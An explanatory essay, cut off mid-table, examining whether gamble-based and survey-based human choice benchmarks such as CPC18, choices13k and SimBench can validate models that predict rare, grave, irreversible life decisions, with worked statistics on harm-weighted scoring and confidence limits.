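# Rare, high-stakes decisions and the benchmarks of human choice

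## Human choice benchmarks and the decisions they aim to predict

A human choice benchmark is a fixed set of choice problems with recorded human answers, which researchers use to score how well a model predicts those answers. Many of the problems involve gambles, which pay stated amounts with stated probabilities. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced choices13k, a benchmark of more than 13,000 such problems. On its sample screen, option B has a 60% chance of paying 1, a 10% chance each of paying 44 or 48, and a 20% chance of paying 50. The participant picks B, gains 50, sees that A would have paid 16, and goes on to the next trial. If the experimenters later draw that trial for payment, the participant earns a five-dollar bonus.

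A couple deciding whether to have a child don't have a list of outcomes and probabilities, and neither does a woman who must tell the doctors whether to end her father's treatment. They choose once and can't make up for a mistake in a later trial. A general model of human choice ought to cover these choices under uncertainty too, but it is much less clear whether a good score on the benchmark gambles is evidence that it does.

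### From recorded answers to a score

The 2018 Choice Prediction Competition, CPC18, is a clean example of the procedure. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe how the organisers published people's choices in 210 problems, kept back another 60 until the deadline had passed, and invited teams to predict the missing results. The thing to predict was a share: the proportion of participants who would choose gamble A over gamble B. The usual score for such predictions is the mean squared error,

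MSE = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose A in problem i, qᵢ is the share that the model predicted, and n is the number of problems. A model that predicts 70% where 60% of people chose A has a squared error of 0.01 on that problem. On choices13k, the best neural network that Bourgin and colleagues trained had an error of 0.0091, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 9.5 percentage points. Plain linear regression missed by about 20.

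Squared errors are hard to interpret, so the CPC18 organisers also converted them into an "equivalent number of observations", which is how many people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. For the winning entry, this was about 24 people, a respectable result for a model that gets only a description of the problem.

Other researchers report accuracy. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) measured how often models correctly predicted which option most participants chose. Their main models did so 81% to 85% of the time. Researchers can also score predictions for each participant. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), language models predicted individual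 participants' answers to an investment problem with 62% accuracy, which rose to 76% when the models were also given the participant's earlier conversation.

All these scores measure whether answers match, but two choosers can give the same answer for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models a product choice benchmark of 140,000 trials. Changing the context shifted the models' choices in human-like ways. The theory being tested explains this shift in people as a change in the weight they put on price relative to quality, but the models' weights did not reliably change. *XChoice* (2026) tests for such differences by fitting the same decision model to human choices and to a language model's choices, then comparing the resulting trade-offs. If a model matches people for the wrong reasons, its benchmark score gives no particular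 reason to expect it to match them on new kinds of decision.

Most of the vocabulary comes from two theories. In expected utility theory, a person values a gamble at EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ), where xᵢ is an outcome, pᵢ its probability and u(xᵢ) how much the person values that outcome. If u is the square root, each further dollar adds less than the one before. Option B above, which pays 19.80 on average, is then worth as much to this person as a sure 11.36 (its certainty equivalent), so they would rather have a sure 16. Preferring the sure amount although the gamble pays more on average is risk aversion. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices that expected utility theory predicts wrongly. It values a gamble with a similar sum, V = Σ π(pᵢ) v(xᵢ), but replaces both u and the probabilities. The function v measures outcomes as gains or losses, and losses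 typically count for more than gains of the same size, which is one way to explain why most people turn down a coin flip to win or lose $100. The function π replaces the probabilities with decision weights, which are typically too high for small probabilities.

Prospect theory is still a standard baseline, but it is no longer the best predictor. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the paper on Centaur, a language model trained on transcripts of psychology experiments, uses prospect theory as the comparison for both choices13k and CPC18. In CPC18, a model called BEAST did about twice as well as prospect theory, measured in equivalent observations, even on trials where participants had not yet had full feedback on their choices. BEAST combines an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with a few mental simulations, one of which favours the option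 less likely to bring immediate regret. Its assumptions come from research on how people learn from repeated feedback, so they are an odd basis for predicting a choice that someone makes only once.

### Why AI researchers want models of choice

Bourgin and colleagues write that good predictive models of choice can help build artificial agents "that are better aligned with human preferences". One of those colleagues, Stuart Russell, helped found inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what someone wants by watching what they do.

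Designers cannot write down everything people care about, so an AI system has to infer preferences from behaviour. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people turn preferences into choices. If that assumption is wrong, the system infers the wrong preferences even from good data.

*Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the mistake with a toy example. A short-sighted simulated person on a grid walks to a nearby reward without considering one further off. An observer who assumes that people usually pick the better option concludes that the near reward is worth at least about as much as the far one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

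*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) examines how accurate a model of human choice must be to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. It proves that one can construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors about the person's preferences. It also proves that, under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error about preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of choice lead to better inferences. The second result justifies work on benchmarks, but it depends on those assumptions.

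*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches somebody still learning what is good for them. If the observer can assume only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover the values behind it, including how much better the best action is. This hardly matters for a choice between films, but for a medical decision the size of that difference is a large part of what one would want to know.

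Researchers often name high-stakes applications for their work. Plonsky and colleagues begin with moral dilemmas, autonomous vehicles and "life-saving kidney exchange programs", although their competition is on lotteries. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, directly model how people choose which of two patients should get a kidney. They point out that some people consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. A linear model cannot represent that rule. A neural network might reproduce it, but nobody could read the rule off the network to check it, as people expect to be able to do for decisions of this kind.

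### Stakes, rarity and irreversibility

A decision can be high-stakes, rare or irreversible without being all three, but these properties are easy to conflate because grave decisions tend to have them all.

The stakes of a choice are how much better or worse off it can leave the chooser or someone else. A person with diabetes faces high stakes several times a day, since a badly wrong dose of insulin can put them in hospital, but the choice is routine and they can correct an error if they notice it in time. Rarity is how seldom a choice comes up. A traveller picking a café for breakfast in a town they will visit once will never face that choice again, but the stakes are low and they can go next door if the place looks bad. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would involve a loss close to the original one. Cracking an egg is irreversible, but people do it every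 morning and the stakes are low.

Strictly speaking, every action is irreversible. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit accepts this in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, but calls an action irrevocable only if returning to something near the starting point is impossible or prohibitively difficult. After most actions, a person can get close enough by apologising, compensating or retreating. She also notes that people can sometimes make an irrevocable decision revocable by trying it out first. A couple may live together before they marry, and an academic may teach abroad for a term before accepting a chair there, but having a child cannot be tried out in this way.

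"Rare" causes more confusion, since it can mean that a decision seldom occurs in a person's life, that it seldom appears in a dataset, or that one of its outcomes is unlikely. Marriage is rare in one person's life but frequent globally, as Ullmann-Margalit (2006) remarks in *Big Decisions*, so a researcher could in principle collect any number of examples. A triage doctor often chooses whom to treat first, but such choices may be missing from the data used to build a model. Other choices involve an improbable outcome, such as a gamble with a 1% chance of a large prize, and experimenters have studied these for decades. CPC18 includes versions of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which people will pay only a modest sum for a gamble whose average payoff is infinite because of enormous, very unlikely prizes.

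A tail decision here means one that is rare in a person's life or in the data and has grave or irreversible consequences. An improbable outcome does not make a choice a tail decision, since a participant can choose among a dozen long-shot gambles in a morning. The weighting function π in prospect theory is meant partly to describe such choices. Peterson and colleagues estimated it from nearly 10,000 problems and found that people overweight low probabilities, though much less than earlier applications of the theory suggested. Researchers can learn this about improbable outcomes without recording any decision that changed someone's life.

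### What people count as a big decision

Ullmann-Margalit defines a big decision as a "personal and transformative" one made at a major crossroads in life. She says these decisions have four features: they are likely to change the chooser's future self, the chooser cannot easily reverse them, the chooser knows both of these things at the time, and the rejected option remains a point of comparison. Her term is narrower than "tail decision". *Opting* explicitly excludes choices that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a judge's death sentence. Her definition would presumably also exclude choosing who gets a kidney.

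The first feature causes trouble for the formulas above because expected utility takes the function u as given, and a transformative choice alters u. Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. It is unclear whether the sum should have used his utilities from before or after the change. She argues that the ordinary notion of rational choice falls short here, since nobody can know beforehand what they will come to value. Her argument concerns whether the choice can be rational, and an observer with records of many similar people might still predict it quite well.

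People make some grave decisions without noticing that they are deciding. Ullmann-Margalit calls this drifting. A person takes one small step after another, and only in retrospect can anyone see that the steps settled a career or a marriage. Benchmarks that present labelled options one problem at a time will contain little drifting.

*An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023) provides the best evidence on which decisions people regard as big. In a preliminary study, 62 people explained what makes a decision big, and their answers yielded ten elements. Such a decision is rare, costly and difficult to undo, and its outcomes are uncertain. It takes much contemplation and touches the person's morals or values. It also rules out many other options, affects several areas of life, affects several people and has long-lasting consequences.

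In the main study, 658 Americans aged 20 to 79 each described the ten biggest decisions they had made, 6,580 in all. The most common were starting a new job, getting married, pursuing a degree, having a child and buying a home. Nearly a fifth (18.8%) were decisions to leave things as they were, such as not to marry, which a register of life events would miss. When participants ranked their ten by importance, decisions that were harder to reverse tended to rank higher, but the correlation was only 0.17, so irreversibility is a poor measure of importance even among decisions that people already consider big.

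Some of the gravest decisions were rare. Only 62 of the 6,580 concerned ending a life, often by terminating a pregnancy, yet half of the people who had made such a decision ranked it as their biggest ever. Camilleri suspects that people underreport choices that are embarrassing or run against social norms, so the true number is probably higher. The sample also leaves out anyone without internet access, and it depends on memory. People remember their past choices favorably, and participants judged 62% of their decisions "very good". But if a survey limited to big decisions contains so few of this kind, a dataset that samples choices in general will contain hardly any.

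A more recent framework for major life decisions, by Shahar Hechtlinger and colleagues, draws on personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025), lists its five dimensions: conflicting considerations, change of self, uncertainty about what the outcome will be like to live with, irreversibility, and risk. A choices13k trial involves mainly risk, with only a few dollars at stake. Hechtlinger concludes that researchers should stop simplifying major life decisions to fit models built for simpler problems.

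Camilleri seems undecided about whether small or imagined choices in the laboratory are good models of big ones. Camilleri calls the assumption "dubious" because no laboratory study can reproduce the consequences, but on the next page presumes that models of small gambles could also be informative about big decisions. Both views may be partly right, but a survey of remembered decisions cannot show how far, because it does not test a model's predictions.

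## What the main benchmarks contain and what they leave out

Whether small gambles can stand in for big decisions depends partly on how small the gambles are and what participants could lose. Both are easy to check for the main gambling benchmarks because researchers usually publish their problems and payment rules. The largest reported payment is about $50.

### CPC15 and CPC18

The 2015 competition, CPC15, began as an attempt to bring order to theories of choice. Psychologists and economists had found many anomalies, or choice patterns that expected utility theory does not predict. They tended to explain different anomalies with different models, so nobody could say which model to use for a new problem. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), Erev, Ert and Plonsky defined a space of choice problems wide enough to reproduce 14 of these anomalies. The space's 11 dimensions include the payoffs,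 their probabilities, and whether participants see the results of their choices.

The CPC15 organisers designed 30 problems to reproduce the anomalies, selected 60 more at random, and then added a final test set of 60. CPC18 includes all 150 of these problems and 120 new ones.

A participant works through 30 problems and chooses 25 times in each, for a total of 750 choices. A CPC18 session lasted about 45 minutes, which leaves under four seconds per choice. The participant sees no results in the first five trials of a problem. After each later trial, the screen shows what they won and what the other option would have paid.

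This feedback changes what people choose. In one CPC15 problem, the options are a sure 3 shekels and an 80% chance of 4. People chose the sure option 58% of the time before feedback and 40% of the time once they could see the results. Four-fifths of the choices in both competitions come from trials with feedback.

Repetition alone seems to matter less. Erev and colleagues ran a control condition in which 60 people faced each of the 30 problems only once, without feedback. The participants' choices closely resembled those in the first five trials of the main experiment. Anyone using these data to study one-off decisions should therefore look only at the first five trials of each problem.

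The payment rule is the same in both competitions. At the end of the session, the organisers draw one trial at random and pay its outcome on top of a fee for taking part. Because only one trial counts, participants can't offset a loss in one trial with a gain in another. In CPC15 the fee was 30 shekels, or 10 shekels more than the largest possible loss in the problem drawn, whichever was higher. If that problem was a choice between accepting and refusing a coin flip to win or lose 50 shekels, the fee was 60 shekels. A participant who refused went home with 60 shekels, and one who accepted went home with 110 or 10.

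A loss reduces the participant's payment, but nobody leaves with less than 10 shekels. In the first CPC15 study, payments ranged from 10 to 110 shekels. The highest payment in CPC18's new experiments was 183 shekels, or about $50, according to Plonsky and colleagues.

The published dataset, *All raw data for CPC18*, describes its 694,500 records as "consequential choices". This is a fair description in experimental economics, since the organisers could have paid out any one of them, but each choice had only a 1 in 750 chance of being paid out. A difference of 50 shekels between two outcomes therefore changed a participant's expected pay by about two US cents.

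The payoffs are also narrow in range. An algorithm generated the new CPC18 problems and discarded any with an outcome below −50 or above 256 shekels, so the worst possible loss was about $14. The smallest probability that the algorithm assigns to a branch of an option is 1%, though a branch can lead to a further lottery, which makes single outcomes rarer. If a 1% branch leads to a symmetric lottery with nine outcomes, the chance of the highest one is

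0.01 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 25,600. However, this outcome is only 4 shekels better than the lottery's average. A skewed lottery can do more: the top prize can be 247 shekels above the average, with a chance of 1 in 12,800. No such freak outcome can cost anyone more than 50 shekels.

The CPC15 problems that test whether people overweight rare events used probabilities of 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, while Kahneman and Tversky's classic evidence for overweighting came from a probability of 1 in 1,000. Before feedback, people showed little sign of overweighting in the CPC15 problems, though they took the long shot more often at 1 in 100 (51%) than at 1 in 20 (39%). Erev and colleagues suggest that the tendency may grow as events become rarer. If so, a model fitted to these problems will underestimate the effect for a one-in-a-million risk.

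### What a loss costs in choices13k

Bourgin and colleagues built choices13k by drawing 13,006 problems from the CPC15 space and giving them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, 16 people answered each problem. The benchmark exists in several versions, and Peterson and colleagues later analyzed 9,831 problems.

Each participant received $0.75 plus a bonus. To set the bonus, the experimenters drew one of the rewards that the participant had earned and paid 10% of it, or nothing if the reward was negative. If x is the reward drawn, then

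pay = $0.75 + 0.1 × max(x, 0).

A $50 win therefore pays a bonus of $5, while a $50 loss pays no bonus, the same as a reward of zero. If the largest reward is $256, as the largest payoff in CPC18 is 256 shekels, the largest possible bonus is $25.60. Each participant faced 20 problems, so before the draw a $50 win was worth only about 25 cents on average.

If the experimenters draw the earlier coin flip to win or lose 50, a participant who refused it gets $0.75, and one who accepted gets either $5.75 or $0.75. Accepting cannot leave anyone worse off, so a participant who cared only about money should accept every time. In CPC15, accepting the same flip could have cost a participant 50 shekels.

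The rule can even favour a terrible gamble over a small sure loss. Suppose option A loses $5 for certain, while option B has a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $10. B's stated payoffs average a loss of $44, but B has a 10% chance of paying a $1 bonus, while A never pays one. Where every outcome of both options is zero or negative, the choice is effectively hypothetical, because it makes no difference to the participant's pay.

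Participants don't seem to have exploited this much. Peterson and colleagues fitted a model that could switch between two value functions, and one of the functions it learned showed loss aversion. So in at least some problems, people avoided losses that would have cost them nothing. Perhaps they forgot the rule, or perhaps working out its implications wasn't worth the few cents involved. Either way, the choices13k data on losses show how people respond to a description of a loss. They may still be a good guide to behaviour when the loss is real, but the payment rule gives no reason to think so.

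### Psych-101 and Twin-2K-500

Psych-101, the training data for Centaur, covers a much wider range of tasks. It contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Besides gambles, it includes memory tests, learning tasks and games in which a participant tries out several slot machines to find the one that pays best. The experiments have different payment rules, and many consist of long runs of similar trials. This variety makes Psych-101 a better test of a general model of behaviour than gambles alone, but the stakes are still those of a psychology experiment.

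Twin-2K-500, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, covers fewer people in far more detail. About 2,000 Americans answered some 500 questions over four waves of surveys, including personality scales, reasoning tests, versions of classic experiments and questions about what they would buy at a given price. The last wave repeats some earlier questions, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy with how consistently people answer the same question twice. Anyone trying to predict one person's grave decision would want this kind of detailed record. But the dataset tests predictions of survey answers, and most of the choices in the surveys are hypothetical.

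### The 20 datasets in SimBench

The broadest of these benchmarks is SimBench. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 existing datasets to test how well language models predict the distribution of a group's answers. The main version has 7,167 test questions. Grouping the datasets by what they asked people to do gives this picture:

| Kind of question | Datasets | Test questions | Does the answer affect the respondent? |
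|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of opinions, beliefs and circumstances | OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, European Social Survey, Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, ISSP, TISP, ConspiracyCorr | 3,530 | No |
| Ratings of jokes, sentences and chatbot replies | Jester, ChaosNLI, DICES | 1,136 | No |
| Knowledge and reasoning questions | WisdomOfCrowds, OSPsychMGKT, NumberGame | 1,114 | No |
| Moral dilemmas | MoralMachine, MoralMachineClassic | 515 | No |
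| Gambles | choices13k | 500 | A small bonus |
| Personality and attitude scales | OSPsychBig5, OSPsychMACH, OSPsychRWAS | 372 | No |

Judging by the dataset descriptions in SimBench's appendix, choices13k is the only one of the 20 datasets that records choices with real consequences for the chooser, and it supplies 7% of the test questions. A few survey questions ask about real behaviour, such as whether the respondent has joined an environmental protest in the past five years, but the answers don't include the options the person had or what they knew at the time. The second version of SimBench, which tests predictions for particular demographic groups, draws only on five large surveys and contains no gambles.

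For SimBench, Hu and colleagues wanted many participants per question, licences that allow redistribution, self-contained questions that a person answers in one turn, and multiple-choice or ordered answers. Each rule makes it easier to compare models, and none was meant to exclude grave decisions. But a woman's decision about whether to end her father's medical treatment could enter SimBench only as a self-contained question with fixed answers, put to many people and released under a suitable licence.

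Sixteen of the 20 datasets require groups of at least 100 or 300 people, and nobody else has faced her decision. A researcher could pool it with other families' decisions, but those families had different patients, prognoses and doctors, so they did not answer the same question. Even pooling all 62 decisions to end a life in Camilleri's survey would fall short of 100.

Her decision also fits the one-turn rule poorly, because she will probably make it over several conversations while her father's condition changes. She doesn't have a fixed list of answers either, since she might ask for another week, get a second opinion or leave the matter to her brother. Even if the hospital has a good record of all this, it can't simply publish it under an open licence.

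The SimBench appendix lists 19 well-known datasets that Hu and colleagues considered and rejected, 12 of them because of licensing restrictions. Those 12 include the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover topics such as births and child deaths. Another dataset was rejected because its answers were free text. The datasets that benchmark builders choose from contain few rare, high-stakes decisions. Most of the ones SimBench rejected are themselves surveys or tests, so including them would not have added many such decisions.

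Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their format excludes decisions with several steps. They also warn against relying on simulated human behaviour for tasks where doing so could cause harm.

### Grave questions with no consequences

The Moral Machine is the most obvious possible exception, since its subject is life and death. The website asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill a woman, a boy and a girl, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a woman and two elderly people. SimBench uses 492,921 volunteers' answers to 2,073 such dilemmas.

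None of these volunteers killed anyone or had to live with the result. They also had all the facts, whereas a driver in a real emergency would not know who was going to die. The related MoralMachineClassic dataset is even further from a real decision. One of its questions describes a man standing next to a railway switch and asks what he should do, so the respondent is judging someone else's choice.

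The Moral Machine aims to find out what people consider morally acceptable, which may be exactly what someone designing rules for autonomous vehicles needs to know. A model that predicts the answers well has learned what people approve of in an imagined accident, but showing that it can also predict what they do in a real one would take separate evidence.

OpinionQA takes its questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of American adults, and SimBench uses 736 of them. Most of OpinionQA's questions do not involve a choice, and none involves a high-stakes one. One question asks respondents whether they live comfortably or struggle to meet basic expenses. The answer may well help predict whether a person will sell their house, but the benchmark does not test this.

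The table below puts the benchmarks side by side. Dollar values for the two competitions are approximate.

| Benchmark | Number of items | Real or hypothetical | Largest actual payment | Repeated or one-off | Any irreversible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC15 | 150 problems | Real, but only one trial counts | 110 shekels ($29) in the first study | 25 trials per problem | No |
| CPC18 | 270 problems | Real, but only one trial counts | 183 shekels ($50) in the new experiments | 25 trials per problem | No |
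| choices13k | 13,006 problems | Wins real at 10% of face value, losses free | At most about $26, if rewards stop at $256 | Repeated | No |
| Psych-101 | Over 10 million choices in 160 experiments | Mixed | Differs by experiment | Mostly repeated | No |
| SimBench | 7,167 questions in the main version | Real only for the 500 gambles | As for choices13k | One-off questions | Only imagined deaths |
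| OpinionQA | 736 questions, as used in SimBench | Survey answers | Nothing that depends on the answer | One-off | No |
| Moral Machine | 2,073 dilemmas, as used in SimBench | Hypothetical | None | One-off dilemmas | Only imagined deaths |
| Twin-2K-500 | About 500 questions | Survey answers, mostly imagined choices | Small sums at most | Mostly one-off, some repeated later | No |

### What people say they face

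One can also start by asking people which risky choices they face, as Frey and Fischer did in *Mapping the Ecology of Risk* (2025). In a series of population surveys, they collected the risky choices that matter in the everyday lives of 4,380 people in Switzerland and reduced these to an inventory of 100. They present the inventory partly as a guide for researchers deciding what a new measure of risk-taking should include.

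In a related study, Fischer, Lob and Frey compared the risky choices on laypeople's lists with those on researchers' lists. The two sets shared only 18% of their choices. If a panel of experts wrote new questions to make benchmarks more realistic, they would probably leave out much of what other people regard as risky.

Neither study shows that gambles are useless for predicting these choices. A follow-up to the inventory with 933 people found that risk preference, the general willingness to take risks, carried over to the real-life choices to some degree. This is mildly encouraging for the benchmarks because it suggests that the same trait plays some part in both kinds of choice. But a correlation across people could exist even if a model fitted to gambles got most of the individual choices wrong. The inventory also mixes grave choices with ones that are only risky. To turn it into a benchmark,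 someone would still have to find out what people chose and what they knew at the time.

### Why nobody has simply added the missing decisions

The most basic obstacle is ethical, because experimenters can randomly assign people to a gamble over 3 shekels but not to one over their home or health. Even the modest losses in CPC15 came out of a fee that the organisers had provided. Imagined losses avoid this problem, but people's answers may be less reliable. In a pilot study, Erev and colleagues offered people a hypothetical gamble with a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a 90% chance of winning 1. More than 30% of participants preferred it to doing nothing, even though it loses about 99 on average. The organisers took this as a reminder that hypothetical questions make answers noisier, and used only real payments from then on.

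Real payments become expensive as the stakes rise. CPC18's 926 participants earned about $11 each on average, so payments totalled roughly $10,000. If the organisers had multiplied every sum by a thousand, the worst loss would have been about $14,000, a serious financial setback. Payments would then have totalled about $10 million, and participants still would not have lost any of their own money.

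Observing decisions that people make anyway avoids this expense, but it takes time. The consequences of a marriage or a change of career unfold over years, whereas a gamble pays out in seconds, and, as Ullmann-Margalit argues, the person's preferences may change along the way. To learn how the decision turned out, a researcher has to follow people for all that time, and some will drop out.

Privacy limits what researchers can share even when they have the data. To protect participants, SimBench publishes only the distribution of answers in each group. This works well for a survey with thousands of respondents, but offers much less protection when a group consists of the four people in a town who donated a kidney.

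Small samples are partly a result of all these difficulties, but they would be a problem anyway. Most of these benchmarks ask a model to predict the share of people who choose an option. If n people choose once each and the true share is p, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If half of people would choose an option, the standard error of the estimated share is 5 percentage points with 100 participants and 12.5 with 16. Bourgin and colleagues point out that needing many participants per problem limited the number of problems in CPC15 and CPC18, even though gambles are about the cheapest choices to study. When a decision is faced by one person once, there is no share to estimate. Researchers can pool similar decisions, but they first have to decide which differences between them don't matter, and for grave decisions that may be most of what they were trying to find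 out.

### The case for artificial gambles

Much of what the gambling benchmarks leave out is defensible. Researchers built them to test theories of choice, and such tests need controlled variation more than realism.

The choice between a sure 3 shekels and an 80% chance of 4 shows why. In a companion problem, the organisers divided both chances of winning by four, so that participants chose between a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4. Set the utility of winning nothing to zero. According to expected utility theory, a person prefers the sure 3 in the first problem if

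u(3) > 0.8 u(4).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 u(3) > 0.2 u(4),

which is the condition for preferring the 25% chance of 3 in the second problem. Whatever someone's utility function is, they should make the same choice in both. But before feedback, Erev and colleagues found that the share of choices for the 3-shekel option fell from 58% to 39%. This is a version of the Allais paradox, and it counts against the theory without anyone having to measure a utility function.

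Records of real decisions would be a poor substitute for experimental gambles. An experimenter can divide all the probabilities in a problem by four and change nothing else, but real decisions differ in dozens of ways at once, and the people who face one option are rarely comparable to those who face another. The large number of problems in the benchmark also allowed Peterson and colleagues to show that the value people put on one gamble depends on the gamble next to it, which would have been very hard to establish from a few dozen problems.

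So the datasets do what their creators built them to do. A counterexample worth 3 shekels is as good as any other for refuting a theory that is supposed to cover all choices. It is harder to use the datasets to show that a theory does cover all choices. Selecting problems at random guards against cherry-picking within the space, but the organisers set its boundaries, and a theory that predicts thousands of gambles inside them has not been tested on anything outside. Plonsky and colleagues raise a related worry about their own field. They think the search for interesting anomalies has led researchers to study uncommon situations, and that researchers who want to predict choices would do better to rely on findings that hold across many kinds of situation.

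## How an average score can hide failure on rare decisions

Suppose researchers overcame these obstacles and put 20 real tail decisions into a benchmark of 10,000 items. The other 9,980 items are gambles, survey questions and other ordinary choices, and the score is the share of items on which a model predicts the human answer. Getting all 20 tail decisions wrong rather than right lowers a model's score by 0.2 percentage points. For a model that is right about 85% of the time, the standard error of the score is √(0.85 × 0.15/10,000), or about 0.36 points, so failing every tail decision would lower the score by less than its standard error.

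### Counting errors by the harm they do

A hypothetical Model A predicts 85% of the ordinary items correctly but only 30% of the tail decisions. A hypothetical Model B predicts 80% of the ordinary items correctly and 90% of the tail decisions.

| Model | Ordinary errors | Tail errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,497 | 14 | 84.89% |
| B | 1,996 | 2 | 80.02% |

Accuracy counts all errors equally, and by that measure A leads by almost five points. A harm-weighted score instead counts each error in proportion to the harm it would do. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a tail error does c units, the total harm is 1,497 + 14c for A and 1,996 + 2c for B. B makes 499 more ordinary errors and 12 fewer tail errors, so it does less harm when a tail error is more than about 42 times (499/12) as harmful as an ordinary one.

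The same reasoning works for any two models. Let t be the share of tail decisions, e a model's error rate on ordinary items and E its error rate on tail decisions. The average harm per item is

H = (1 − t)e + tcE.

If B is worse on ordinary items but better on the tail, it does less harm when

c > [(1 − t)/t] × [(e_B − e_A)/(E_A − E_B)].

The first bracket is the odds against an item being a tail decision, here 499 to 1. The second is B's disadvantage on ordinary items divided by its advantage on tail decisions, or 0.05/0.60. With only 2 tail decisions in 10,000 items, the break-even ratio would be about 417. The ratio should rise as tail decisions become rarer, because a rare error deserves less weight than an equally bad common one. Accuracy accounts for how often errors occur but not how severe they are.

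Mean squared error doesn't solve the problem. It penalises large misses more than small ones, but it measures misses in the predicted share of people who choose an option, regardless of the stakes. A model that missed by 50 percentage points on all 20 tail items would add 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005 to its average error. That increase would be easy to overlook beside the best choices13k network's error of 0.0091.

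Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, make a similar complaint about benchmarks that score answers only as right or wrong. They asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, to write 20 separate programs for a statistics competition from 2016. Three programs didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and two missed by more than 100 billion standard deviations. A pass mark would put those two in the same category as a program that narrowly failed. The competition didn't test human choice, but the results show how much a single model's errors can vary in size.

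### What a perfect record on 20 items is worth

A third imaginary model, C, gets only 60% of the ordinary items right but makes no errors on the tail. This looks reassuring until one asks how bad C could be and still have got all 20 right. If its true error rate on tail decisions is p, and the items are independent, the chance of no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

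(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model makes no errors on 20 rare decisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 13.9%. A model that gets one in seven such decisions wrong would still get all 20 right nearly 5% of the time.

For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that people who monitor the safety of medicines use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. The article also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is, because it gives an upper limit rather than a best guess.

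Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 tail items with no errors, or roughly 4,700 with one error. If tail decisions made up 0.2% of the items, as in the example, a benchmark with 2,995 of them would contain about 1.5 million items. The same rule applies to subgroups. If 60 of the 3,000 items concern ending medical treatment, a perfect record on those 60 is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 5% for that kind of decision.

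In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. A model that does harm on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test without a failure. Kaur still sees value in such tests for more common harms. If a model gets through 299 prompts without a failure, that is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level, and several public test suites are larger than that.

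Kaur also points out that test items are seldom independent, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. Suppose a team wrote 3,000 tail dilemmas from 120 templates, 25 to a template, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the dilemmas would carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The limit would then be about 0.34%, not 0.1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough one, but the direction is not in doubt.

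An error rate of 0.1% is an unrealistic target for predicting human choices, because two families in nearly the same position may decide differently, and people don't always give the same answer to the same question twice. It would be more sensible to try to estimate the error rate on rare decisions reasonably well. About 400 independent items would be enough to estimate a rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points. The 0.1% target does make sense for errors that should almost never happen, such as predicting with near certainty that a patient would refuse a treatment they would in fact accept.

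### From $20 to $20,000

Adding more items doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. Kaur notes that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on failures elsewhere unless something links the two. With gambles, the link is usually a utility function, which researchers fit to small payoffs and assume keeps its shape for large ones.

Consider two people who each value a 50% chance of $20 at $5. The first has square-root utility, u(x) = √x. The gamble is worth 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24 to this person, which is also the utility of a sure $5. The second has exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax), with a = 0.1219. For a 50% chance of a prize X, the second person's certainty equivalent is

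−(1/a) × ln(½ + ½e^(−aX)),

which also comes to $5 when X is $20. For other prizes the two people come apart.

| Prize, with a 50% chance | Square-root utility | Exponential utility |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.50 | $3.56 |
| $20 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
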